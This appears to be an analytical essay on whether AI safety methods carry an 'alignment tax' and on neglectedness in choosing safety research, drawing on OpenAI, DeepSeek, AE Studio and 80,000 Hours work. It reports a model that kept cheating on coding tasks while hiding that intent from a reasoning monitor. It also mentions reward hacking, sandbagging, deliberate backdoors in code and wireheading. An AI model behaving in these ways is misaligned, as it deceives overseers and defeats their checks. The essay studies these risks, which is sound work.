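In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested process supervision on competition mathematics. They had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and used a reward model to pick the best one. They trained one reward model on whether the final answers were right, and another on about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers and 69.6% for simply taking the most common answer. The comparison is not quite fair because the two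 reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that removed this difference.

The researchers also argued for process supervision on safety grounds. A model rewarded only for right answers may learn to reach them by reasoning that no human would endorse, whereas process supervision rewards reasoning that people have checked. They wrote that the method had a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, and hoped that this would lead others to adopt it. In Leike's terms, the performance tax was negative, but the development tax was not, because the method required paying for 800,000 judgments. They also used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

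DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried training with process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning, but gave them up and listed them among the unsuccessful attempts in its January 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Outside mathematics, it is hard to define a step of reasoning and even harder to judge whether it is correct. Automatic judgments were not reliable enough, and human ones would have taken too long. A model in training also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek agreed with OpenAI's finding that process reward models are good at choosing the best of several answers, but thought that in large-scale training the benefit did not justify the extra computing. It trained an early version, R1-Zero, mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and the model's score on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad rose from 15.6%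 to 71.0%.

DeepSeek's experience is consistent with OpenAI's measurement, but it shows how quickly a negative tax can turn positive. The tax depends on how a safety method compares with the best alternative that lacks the safety benefit. In 2023 process supervision beat the alternative, but by 2025 companies had learned to get much more from rewarding answers alone. Research on step-by-step feedback continued, and Rosenblatt's list includes Step-KTO, a 2025 method that improved accuracy in mathematics by marking each step and the final answer as correct or incorrect. But a company that adopts a safety method only because it is profitable has no reason to keep it once something else is more profitable.

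AE Studio believed that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in the same month as AE Studio's essay, used process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning. It considered o1 the strongest evidence yet that this method improves both capabilities and alignment, because o1 had scored about four times better on a hard jailbreak test. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI's public documentation neither confirmed nor denied using the method. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) later gave a different account of how the company made such models safer. OpenAI taught them the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about the policies before answering. During reinforcement learning, the reward model that judged safety saw the answers but not the reasoning. OpenAI may still have rewarded individual steps in mathematics, but o1's jailbreak score is poor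 evidence that it did.

OpenAI hid the reasoning partly to avoid teaching the models to write deceptive reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025), also from OpenAI, demonstrated this risk. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a second model found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. They suggested that developers may need to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training the reasoning directly, even where doing so would improve the model. Penalising bad intentions differs from rewarding correct steps in a proof, which may well be harmless. Still, two years after OpenAI presented supervision of a model's reasoning as a safety method with a negative tax, its researchers were recommending that companies give up some performance to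 avoid one form of it.

### Self-other overlap

AE Studio has also tested self-other overlap fine-tuning, an idea from its third group of examples. The method tries to make a model represent itself and others in similar ways, on the theory that deceiving somebody requires representing the two differently. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they concern the model or somebody else. They then adjust the model until its internal activity is similar for both.

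In March 2025, Berg and others at AE Studio posted results for three open models. In the main test, the model has an expensive object in one room and a cheap one in another, and a thief asks where to find the expensive one. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral sent the thief to the wrong room in 73.6% of trials before the training and 17.2% afterwards. For two larger models, the rate fell from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7%. The Mistral model showed no loss of general ability, while the larger ones lost a little.

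The alignment tax in these experiments was therefore about zero or slightly positive. That is a good result for a safety method, and the cases of Anthropic and Moonshot suggest that some companies would accept a loss of capability this small. But AE Studio had said that self-other overlap might add capabilities, and the experiments showed no such gain. A small loss isn't surprising, because an assistant booking a flight has to remember that the customer, not the assistant, is travelling. The test is also rather odd, since many people would think it right to mislead a thief.

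### Safety training in reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study from outside the leading companies, measured how much safety training weakens a model's reasoning. The researchers took an open model with 32 billion parameters that already reasoned well and trained it separately on two sets of safety examples. Each example in the first set showed very brief thinking about a harmful request, followed by a standard refusal. Training on this set almost eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell by about 31 percentage points. The second set, SafeChain, contained longer reasoning before each safe answer. Training on it lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, but harmful answers fell by only about half. The SafeChain paper had reported that the set preserved reasoning performance in tests on smaller models.

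Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced the alignment tax further in *STAR-1*. They trained models on 1,000 selected examples in which a model reasons about a written safety policy before it answers. Across these models, safety scores improved by an average of 40% and reasoning scores fell by an average of 1.1%.

The difference between 31 points and about 1% probably arises because examples with almost no reasoning teach a model to stop reasoning, even on mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The larger loss therefore reflects a crude method rather than safety training in general. Better research quickly reduced the side effects, as it did with Anthropic's classifiers. The numbers are only roughly comparable, though, because the studies used different models and tests. All the studies also added safety training to a finished open model, and a company that trains for reasoning and safety together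 may lose less performance.

None of these averages was negative. There is no obvious reason why training a model to refuse dangerous requests should also make it better at mathematics, though AE Studio's hope would be better founded if it did.

### The helpful part and the harmless part

One commenter on AE Studio's essay argued that this is true of RLHF as well. Raters reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and in the commenter's view the commercial gain comes from helpfulness. If raters rewarded only helpfulness, the model would lose no capabilities and might gain some, because it would no longer refuse things that users wanted. The commenter granted that collecting ratings for both qualities together may be cheaper than separating them, so including harmlessness could lower the cost of creating the model. But it would still make the model less useful whenever somebody used it.

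Suppose, with invented numbers, that a raw model handles 40 out of 100 customer requests well. After training for helpfulness alone, it handles 90. After training for both helpfulness and harmlessness, it handles 87, because it refuses three legitimate requests that sound dangerous. No company would sell the raw model if it could sell the one trained only to be helpful, so the relevant comparison is between 87 and 90, a loss of three requests. Comparing 87 with the raw model's 40 gives a gain of 47, which looks like a large negative tax.

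The early experiments support the commenter. When OpenAI collected training data for InstructGPT, it told raters to value helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The resulting model produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more than GPT-3 when asked for toxic text, as one would expect of a model that had learned mainly to follow instructions. Anthropic trained models to be both helpful and harmless, and found a measurable tension between the two. Its larger reward models were better at judging both qualities and less sensitive to the mix of helpful and harmless examples in their training data. This suggests that training for harmlessness reduces helpfulness less in larger models, but not that it improves the product.

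Rosenblatt answered by separating two kinds of technique. Some can improve either alignment or capabilities, depending on how a developer uses them, and he agreed that these don't inherently have a negative tax. Others inherently improve both, and he considered RLHF the best example. He also thought it a stretch to call refusals a loss of capability, since RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its raw version, which goes far beyond whether the model will use rude words. He is right about the size of the difference, but he again compares the finished product with the raw model, and the commenter's point was that a company has a third choice.

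AE Studio would have a better answer if some customers are willing to pay for harmlessness itself. A bank doesn't want its customer-service chatbot to insult people or explain how to launder money, and may prefer a model that refuses too often to one that refuses too rarely. AE Studio now makes a similar argument to the American government, that an unpredictable model is a liability in national security and critical infrastructure. It offers its research to defence agencies, so it has an interest in the argument, but the argument is plausible. In such markets the harmlessness part of training could have a negative tax even by the commenter's standard. The tax would then depend on the customer, and is unlikely to be negative for a hobbyist who wants as few refusals as possible.

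Another reader thought AE Studio had proved too little, because an AI that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so teaching it to follow them improves both almost by definition. In this reader's example of a real alignment tax, the raw model would be reluctant to work but would sometimes write professional code containing a subtle and clearly deliberate backdoor, a hidden way for an intruder to get in. After RLHF, it would reliably write beginner's code with no backdoors, so the training would make it safer but less useful. Safety and usefulness also differ in the case of sandbagging, where the developer wants to know something about the model that the customer never sees.

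Another objection was that if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to improve capabilities, spending on alignment still costs it something, even when the alignment method brings some improvement. Suppose $1 million buys either a safety method that raises a test score by 5 points or ordinary engineering that raises it by 8. A company that can afford only one gives up 3 points by choosing safety. Rosenblatt replied that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. That may be true, but showing it requires comparing the method with the best use a company could make of the same money, and few of the measurements above do so. DeepSeek's report is an exception, and in that comparison the safety-relevant method did worse.

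### Safe AI and dangerous AI

Another commenter accepted that alignment work can improve products but asked whether this makes the future any safer. The commenter argued that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while a dangerous form of very powerful AI remained easier to build than a safe one, and thought AE Studio was far too hasty in treating such a situation as grounds for optimism.

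Suppose the world is ten years away from being able to build a dangerous AI system and fourteen years away from being able to build a safe one. Alignment researchers then discover a training method that brings both three years closer. The method improves every product and every company adopts it, so the measured alignment tax is negative. But the dangerous system still comes four years before the safe one. To narrow that gap, the method must speed up work on the safe system more than work on the dangerous one.

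AE Studio agreed that useful side effects do not by themselves make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It replied that it has in mind techniques so effective that anyone who wants the most capable AI must adopt them and abandon approaches that would bring similar gains without the safety, not every capability gain that comes out of alignment research. This answers the objection in principle, since such a technique would make safe AI easier to build. It is also a much stricter requirement than a negative tax, because it must be impossible to get the same capability gain without the safety.

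RLHF fails this requirement because developers can use it and leave out the safety benefit. One of AE Studio's critics observed that it could train a spam detector, but also a spambot, by asking people how human its messages look and how much they make them want to buy something. The critic thought the spambot would be easier to train, and argued that RLHF makes the overall problem worse because it hides failures that raters can't recognise and makes AI more valuable to build. AE Studio granted much of the first complaint, but replied that models without any such training would explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asked, and that this kind of misuse could also be catastrophic. That is a reasonable defence of using RLHF on current models, but it doesn't show that the safety benefit always comes with the technique.

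Prosocial systems are AE Studio's candidate for such a technique. One reader objected that an agent pursuing one goal must become worse at it if it also has to serve another. Rosenblatt replied that this is why he wants to build other people's interests into the agent's own goals, and that many social abilities may depend on the same design. An AI negotiator, for instance, has to understand what the other side wants. But an agent can understand people's interests without caring about them, as swindlers do, and a developer who could produce the understanding alone would have most of what customers pay for.

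### Whether the safety survives further training

AE Studio has since given another reason to look for negative taxes. It expects future models to keep learning after their release, so their alignment will have to survive unplanned changes. It thinks the alignment that survives will be the kind that also makes the model more capable, because further improvement will then select for it instead of stripping it out. RLHF was AE Studio's best example of a negative tax, although it conceded in 2024 that RLHF was imperfect and probably wouldn't scale. It now counts RLHF among the methods that shape a model's behaviour without aligning the underlying model, so by its own account a negative tax is not enough.

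Some evidence supports half of the argument, that later training can erase a disposition an earlier stage put there. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final training of a model. A model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved worse in situations resembling those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. In more realistic tests of chatting and carrying out tasks, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as those trained on documents about badly behaved ones. But the erased disposition was a bad one, and the experiment doesn't show whether a good disposition would have lasted if it had also made the model more capable.

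The selection argument has a gap. Further training preserves a trait if the model would score worse without it, but a safety method may help a model acquire an ability that it can later keep without the safe behavior. Suppose a model learns mathematics faster because its developers reward it for admitting mistakes. Once it knows the mathematics, further training for correct answers may preserve the knowledge and let the admissions disappear. The safe behavior lasts only if it keeps contributing to the score at every later stage, which is a stronger condition than having a negative tax when the developers first used the method.

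Researchers could test this directly by applying a safety method that had improved some ability, training the model further for that ability alone, and measuring both ability and safety throughout. If safety held up much better than it does with methods that don't improve ability, AE Studio would have good evidence for its claim. A company deciding whether to adopt the method would see only the measurements taken before the further training.

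## Why neglected research may be worth more

Defenders of the neglectedness rule would leave profitable safety methods to the companies. Their argument comes from effective altruism, whose followers use it to compare causes as different as malaria and factory farming. It is based on the ITN (importance, tractability and neglectedness) framework. According to the EA Forum's entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 for a project that later became the funder Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt devised a quantitative version in late 2014.

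### Why a dollar may do more in a small field

The framework estimates how much good an extra dollar, or an extra year of work, would do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide for people choosing careers, presents the estimate as a product of three ratios:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / extra dollar)

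Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved. Tractability is the share solved per proportional increase in resources, and 80,000 Hours estimates it by asking how much of the remaining problem people would solve if they doubled their effort. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources that one extra dollar brings, which is 1/R for a field that already has R dollars.

The equation is true by definition, because the terms in the middle cancel. It doesn't by itself imply that work in small fields is worth more, since those fields might also be the least tractable. The neglectedness rule also needs an assumption about returns. 80,000 Hours thinks progress most likely grows with the logarithm of resources. Under that assumption, the share of a problem that has been solved is P = k ln R + c, where R is resources and k and c are constants. Doubling R adds k ln 2, or about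 0.69k, to P, however large the field is. The gain from one more dollar is the slope of this curve, dP/dR = k/R. For two problems with equal importance and equal k, the value of an extra dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the size of the field.

Suppose two problems are equally important, and doubling the funding for either would solve 5% of it. One field has $5 million and the other has $500 million. Solving 5% would cost $5 million in the small field, or $1 million for each 1%, and $500 million in the large field, or $100 million for each 1%. A dollar would therefore do 100 times as much in the small field. A grant of $1 million would do about 91 times as much, because it would use up some of the small field's best opportunities.

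In *The law of logarithmic returns* and a companion essay on the theory, Cotton-Barratt (2015) explains why progress might grow logarithmically with spending. He imagines a field with many separate problems, where some are thousands of times harder than others but no more valuable. Suppose ten problems cost $100,000 each, ten cost $1 million and ten cost $10 million. Researchers who start with the cheapest will spend $1 million on the first ten, $10 million on the next ten and $100 million on the last ten. Each group brings the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before.

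Real researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field where they work on every problem at once. The field had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were logarithmic, an extra unit of effort would achieve half as much after 2,000 units as after 1,000. In the model it achieved about 70% as much. With 200 problems it achieved a little over half as much, so the logarithm was a good approximation as long as plenty of problems remained.

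Some historical evidence also supports the logarithmic law. Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as the law predicts. Cotton-Barratt points to the same pattern in American drug approvals, though he is unsure that running out of easy discoveries fully explains it. He expects the law to fail at the very start and very end of a field, and cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields but with its square root in new ones. If progress on the two problems above followed the same square-root curve, an extra dollar would produce only 10 times as much progress in the small field as in the large one, because progress per extra dollar would be proportional to 1/√R. AI safety is a young field,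 so this smaller advantage may be closer to the truth.

80,000 Hours doesn't rely on such ratios very heavily. It scores each criterion on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, and it is reasonably confident that one problem is the better choice only if the total scores differ by at least four points. Four points mean a hundredfold difference, which is the entire difference between the two fields in the example.

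### What other people will do later

The calculation above uses a field's present size, but replaceability depends on what others will do in future, and a field that is small now may be certain to attract money later. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) lists three meanings that writers have given to neglectedness: that more resources would allow more promising work, that you care about the problem much more than society does, or that few people or dollars are going to it now. Only the last is easy to measure, and it doesn't directly show who will enter the field later.

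Cotton-Barratt observes that the full value of a piece of research would be the right measure of doing it now only if nobody could ever do it later. Since somebody usually will, the value of doing it now depends on how much further along the field will be at each future date as a result. This can reverse a ranking based on current spending. Suppose dangerous AI systems will arrive in 2032, and two problems are equally tractable and equally useful to solve by then. So far, $5 million has been spent on problem A and $20 million on problem B. Assume also that the progress an extra dollar adds is inversely proportional to the total spent on the problem. Judged by current totals, a dollar does four times as much on A. But A turns out to have commercial value, and companies bring its total to $500 million by 2032, while B's reaches only $25 million. If the extra dollar doesn't change what anyone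 else spends, it adds 20 times as much to progress by 2032 when spent on B, even though B is less neglected today.

A crowded field can also contain neglected ideas. A large company team may be working on reward models without trying a particular idea, perhaps because it requires unusual training in another subject. A researcher with that training could join the field and do work that nobody else was about to do.

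The value of a head start also depends on when the danger appears. Solving a problem in 2027 that a company would have solved in 2029 is worth a great deal if the danger appears in 2028, and much less if it appears in 2032.

80,000 Hours admits that it has no general way to account for future effort. It recommends considering where resources are heading and whether markets, governments or other people who want to do good are likely to solve the problem. Markets matter most to the dispute about profitable safety methods, because a researcher who looks only at current spending could choose a small field just before the companies move in.

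### Critch's ratings

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) scored ten research areas on how much they help prevent risks from AI that are morally comparable to human extinction, or worse. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He gave all the scores out of ten and described them as entirely subjective.

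| Research area | Usefulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness when conditions change | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning with many agents | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Limiting side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
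| Interpretability (making AI decisions understandable) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning, which includes RLHF, has the lowest scores. Critch wrote that it had always been crucial to the advertising industry and so was unlikely to become neglected. He thought companies would mostly use it to model consumers just well enough to make products people want to use or advertisements people click on. He expected the same commercial pressure to take care of robustness, because companies can't sell AI products that fail when conditions change.

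Critch's low score for the usefulness of preference learning depends on his view of the danger. He granted that preference learning helps with alignment in the narrow sense. But he thought most of the danger came from interactions among many institutions and AI systems, and that making each system obey its owner would not prevent it. Someone who mainly fears a single powerful system pursuing the wrong goal could accept everything he says about industry and still rate preference learning far higher.

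Interpretability shows how much a field's priority can depend on the date. Critch expected companies to invest in it because developers work faster when they understand their own systems, and he predicted that its neglect score would fall from 6 in 2020 to 2 in 2030. If we multiply usefulness by neglect, interpretability ranks second of the ten fields with the 2020 neglect scores, behind accountability, and ties for fifth with the predicted 2030 scores. This calculation is crude, because a score of 8 need not mean twice as much as a score of 4. Critch still recommended interpretability to people starting out in 2020, but said he might become less enthusiastic if the work came to serve only commercial or military aims.

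The two kinds of score also differ for agent foundations. Critch considered it the most neglected area in all three years but gave it only 3 for usefulness, partly because people could misuse the results, though he valued it highly as an education in the subject. The neglect scores themselves depend on what "neglected" means. Critch scored human-robot interaction a point higher each year than he would have based on its size alone, because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it, and by that standard even a fairly large field was too small.

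### Fields that are too small

The logarithm gives its most extreme results for tiny fields, where it is also least reliable. After looking into problems such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, saulius (2020) came to see their extreme neglect as partly a disadvantage (*A cause can be too neglected*). The first people to work on such a problem have to gather the basic knowledge themselves, found an organisation staffed entirely by beginners, and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. Oesterheld similarly guesses that the first $10,000 in most causes goes to setting priorities, organising, or projects that later turn out to be poor choices.

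Returns would then follow an S-shaped curve, shallow at first, then steep, then shallow again. Take P = R² / (R² + 100), with R in millions of dollars, as an invented example. An extra dollar does about three times as much when the field has $5 million as when it has $1 million, and more than 40 times as much as when it has $50 million. On such a curve, the best field to join is a small one that somebody else has already started. Donny Feng argues that the advantage of size can last much longer in some industries. More investment in solar power lowers its cost and speeds its adoption, so a well-known technology may be a better investment than an obscure one.

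The formal framework can accommodate such curves. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* points out that the three ratios follow from the chain rule in calculus, which holds for a curve of any shape. Set-up costs appear as low tractability. saulius accepted this but replied that many people use the framework casually, without adjusting tractability, and that it fails completely for an untouched problem, where any spending is an infinite proportional increase.

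In an interview that saulius quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill described work on AI risk as following an S-curve and thought that by 2020 the field had already finished its set-up work. That makes the objection weaker for AI safety than for baitfish. A researcher who starts on sandbagging can use existing models and testing tools and apply to existing funders. The objection is stronger for an approach that needs its own theory and training before anyone can judge whether it works.

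*Against neglectedness* objects that some research is worth little until it is complete, such as developing a vaccine and perhaps also designing a safe superintelligence. If the work takes a fixed number of hours, the last hour is worth no more than the first, so it hardly matters how many people have already worked on it. This is right when we know roughly how many hours are needed. When we don't, Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefit again grows roughly with the logarithm of resources. Suppose the solution is equally likely to cost $1–10 million, $10–100 million or $100 million–1 billion. Raising the budget from $1 million to $10 million buys a one-in-three chance of success for $9 million. Raising it from $10 million to $100 million buys another one-in-three chance, but for $90 million. Early dollars are therefore still worth more on average, even though most of them will have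 produced nothing usable.

### Why a problem is neglected

Other people may have left a problem alone because they know it is hopeless. *Neglectedness is not enough* notes that a problem can be neglected because it is irrelevant or intractable, and that it is hard to tell which without studying it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes an enormous amount of illness but has few research institutes devoted to it, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to prevent.

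*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* models the value of another dollar as (a + u) / r, where r is existing funding, a is the importance and tractability that you can see, and u is whatever you can't see. If other funders choose at random, or for reasons unrelated to impact, another dollar tends to do more good where r is small. But if they share your values and know u, they will already have put more money where u is high. Suppose you think two problems are equally promising, but well-informed funders have given one 100 times as much as the other. In the extreme case, that problem is 100 times as promising, and an extra dollar does the same good on either problem.

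Tractability is supposed to correct for this, but 80,000 Hours says it is typically the hardest of the three factors to score. According to the same critique, the organisation's published tractability scores were nearly the same for every problem. Funding then largely determines which problems rank highest, even though low funding may be a sign of low tractability.

The critique recommends looking for problems that others neglect for reasons unrelated to impact, especially because their values differ from yours. 80,000 Hours agrees that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for it. This supports the neglectedness rule in AI safety, because a company that funds research based on expected revenue applies a different standard from a researcher trying to prevent a catastrophe. If a company ignores sandbagging because customers can't detect it, its decision is weak evidence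 about whether the research would reduce risk. Neglect by charitable funders and independent safety researchers is a worse sign, because they have similar aims and may have looked at the problem and given up. Companies' own safety teams fall in between. Anthropic has paid for protections with no obvious commercial return, so if its safety researchers avoid a problem, they may have a technical reason.

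### Estimating the factors

*Against neglectedness* also objects to the formula itself. It argues that only good done per dollar matters and that splitting this into factors adds nothing, because the middle terms cancel and any other quantity could replace the percentage increase in resources. The algebra is correct, so the split is useful only if it leads to better guesses. That could happen if people find it easier to guess what doubling the effort would achieve than what one dollar would.

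Multiplying estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness can mislead even when each estimate is good. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, which defends the framework, concedes that the factors are not independent and that this causes some error, but says critics exaggerate it. If a problem is equally likely to have importance 10 and tractability 1, or importance 1 and tractability 10, the product is 10 in both cases. Multiplying the two averages gives 5.5 × 5.5, or about 30, which is three times too high. The result is too high whenever important problems tend to be less tractable, which seems likely in AI safety.

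The result also depends on how broadly we define a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one, and that importance and funding must be measured for the same problem. For example, funding for research on sandbagging in English should count toward the problem of sandbagging by models answering in Portuguese, because a solution found in English would probably carry over. The Portuguese problem is therefore not infinitely neglected, even though it may have no dedicated funding.

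Any ranking of fields is of limited use to a researcher, because she chooses a project and not a whole field. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* quotes a warning that outstanding opportunities may exist in causes the framework ranks low, and weak ones in causes it ranks high. Her abilities also matter. According to 80,000 Hours, the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer, so being well suited to a crowded field could cancel most of the advantage of a neglected one.

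### Results that nobody uses, and results that do harm

The equation counts the good done per share of the problem solved, which is straightforward for distributing malaria nets. In safety research, however, companies may ignore a solution. A small field's tenfold or hundredfold advantage disappears if its results are only a tenth or a hundredth as likely to affect what anyone does, and the figure for neglectedness doesn't measure that likelihood.

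Critch describes one way unprofitable research could be used, through "governance demand", his term for social and political pressure on companies to make AI do or avoid certain things. Legislators usually require only what looks technically possible, and a company can more plausibly say that nobody could meet a demand when the necessary techniques are ten years away than when they already exist. Critch thought that developing such techniques in advance was the most important contribution computer scientists could make to existential safety, and he saw work on fairness and interpretability as early examples. Researchers must guess which demands will arise over the next 10 to 30 years, and even if they guess correctly, somebody still has to pass the law.

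Research may also make matters worse. In 2023, a critic responding to AE Studio's agenda of neglected approaches argued that anyone comparing research ideas should consider, besides the usual three factors, how uncertain they are that the effect will be good at all. The agenda included training AI on signals from people's brains. The critic feared that this would invite wireheading, in which a system learns to produce the rewarding signal directly instead of doing what the signal was supposed to measure.

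A high score for neglectedness doesn't reduce this risk, because neglectedness multiplies harm as well as benefit. A project with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm has an expected value of 0.2 units, which a small error in the probabilities could make negative. A researcher who publishes a harmful result in a neglected field may cause harm that would otherwise not have happened for years, whereas in a crowded field somebody else would probably have published it soon anyway.

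## Learning from human preferences as a test of both rules

Both sides can cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as evidence. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI developed it from 2017, and it became standard in commercial chatbots. A defender of the adoption rule can argue that RLHF is a safety method that spread because it improved the product. A defender of the neglectedness rule can reply that companies would have developed something so profitable anyway, and that the researchers could have spent those years on problems nobody else was going to solve.

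### From research project to ChatGPT

The idea of inferring what people want from their choices comes from economics, and computer scientists had used it in machine learning before 2017. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others with popularising today's version of the method.

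In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano describes his part in that research. He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using ratings generated by a program to show that a model could learn from a practical number of them, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human ratings would be more convincing. An early attempt with language models looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it, built a larger team in 2018 that finished its first language-model project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for commercial use. Some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Leike replaced him.

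John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder) — Reasoning, RLHF, & plan for 2027 AGI* that his team spent most of 2022 on a conversational assistant built on GPT-3.5. OpenAI already had InstructGPT, and the team eventually combined the training data from both efforts. ChatGPT came out that November, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. By 2023, according to Casper and colleagues, RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

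### Neglected in 2017, crowded a few years later

A commenter on LessWrong made the neglectedness argument under a short post by Sam Marks, who later co-wrote the survey by Casper and colleagues. The commenter argued that big AI companies will obviously train their systems on human feedback, because they want the systems to do what they are told, and that people worry about AI risk because they think this won't be enough. On this view, safety researchers should leave RLHF to the companies, which need it for their products anyway, and study how it could fail, for example by teaching a model to do whatever earns approval instead of what people want. The commenter did not claim to hold this view firmly.

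Marks agreed with the argument as a general heuristic, though he cautioned that he was not an active researcher. He added that RLHF might help with alignment enough to be worth working on even in a crowded field, and that safety researchers might try versions that companies would not, such as Redwood Research's attempt to make a reward model's error rate extremely low. Finally, he pointed out that a decade earlier, people in alignment had wondered how anyone could write human values into a reward function by hand. If everybody now assumed that companies would use something like RLHF, he considered that progress, and safety researchers had apparently helped bring it about sooner.

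This last caveat exposes a problem with the word "obviously". Before 2017, according to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. Critch's neglect scores for preference learning fell between 2015 and 2020. A researcher following the neglectedness rule might reasonably have chosen RLHF in 2017 and rejected it a few years later. She would have rejected it in 2017 too if she had foreseen how much money companies would spend on it, but hardly anyone in the field seems to have done so.

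### Why Christiano thinks the work was worth doing

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and train it towards the actions they judge best. He expected simple versions of this method to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm faster than anyone could react. But few researchers would take an interest in these problems while they believed the basic method was impractical. He worked on RLHF partly so that they would start looking for solutions.

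Christiano argues that it is hard to make progress on a difficult alignment problem before somebody has implemented the basic solution. A warning that RLHF would fail in some speculative way persuades few people if nobody has built it or seen the failure. With a working system, researchers can test their predictions about how it fails and learn which other projects to drop. He thinks much of the older alignment research was necessary only if RLHF required an impossibly large number of human judgments, and that the way to find out was to try it.

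More ambitious proposals need the same components. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. In recursive reward modelling, models trained in earlier rounds help people evaluate work they could not judge unaided. Both require developers to train a model on scarce human judgments, which the RLHF team had learned to do. Christiano adds that this practical experience changes how people assess plans. Yudkowsky often dismisses alignment proposals as too complicated to work, but Christiano thinks people who have built such systems know that most of the difficulties can be overcome by working in small steps and testing.

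Christiano admits that timing is the weakest part of this defence. He had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the research that was supposed to follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only on later models. He thinks the most compelling argument against the value of his work is that safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches suited to small models.

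He also does not defend all RLHF research. He thinks a project that improves the method counts as alignment work only if there is an argument that it addresses an important failure. He recommends training models to give correct answers where people can't easily check them, and studying cases where a model seems to know something that it isn't telling us, such as sandbagging. So by 2023, the best-known defender of RLHF was recommending much the same projects as the commenter who wanted to leave RLHF to the companies.

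### The $10 billion estimate

The sharpest criticism of Christiano's work is that it brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano replied in his essay that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled to read this soon after the success of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

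Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending by companies like Google. He guessed that the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that successful products caused half of this variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of the product-related variation to have added $10 billion, which seemed plausible to him for the most successful AI product so far. Christiano replied that if the total was that large, he would probably accept an increase of $10 billion, since that was only 2–5% of it.

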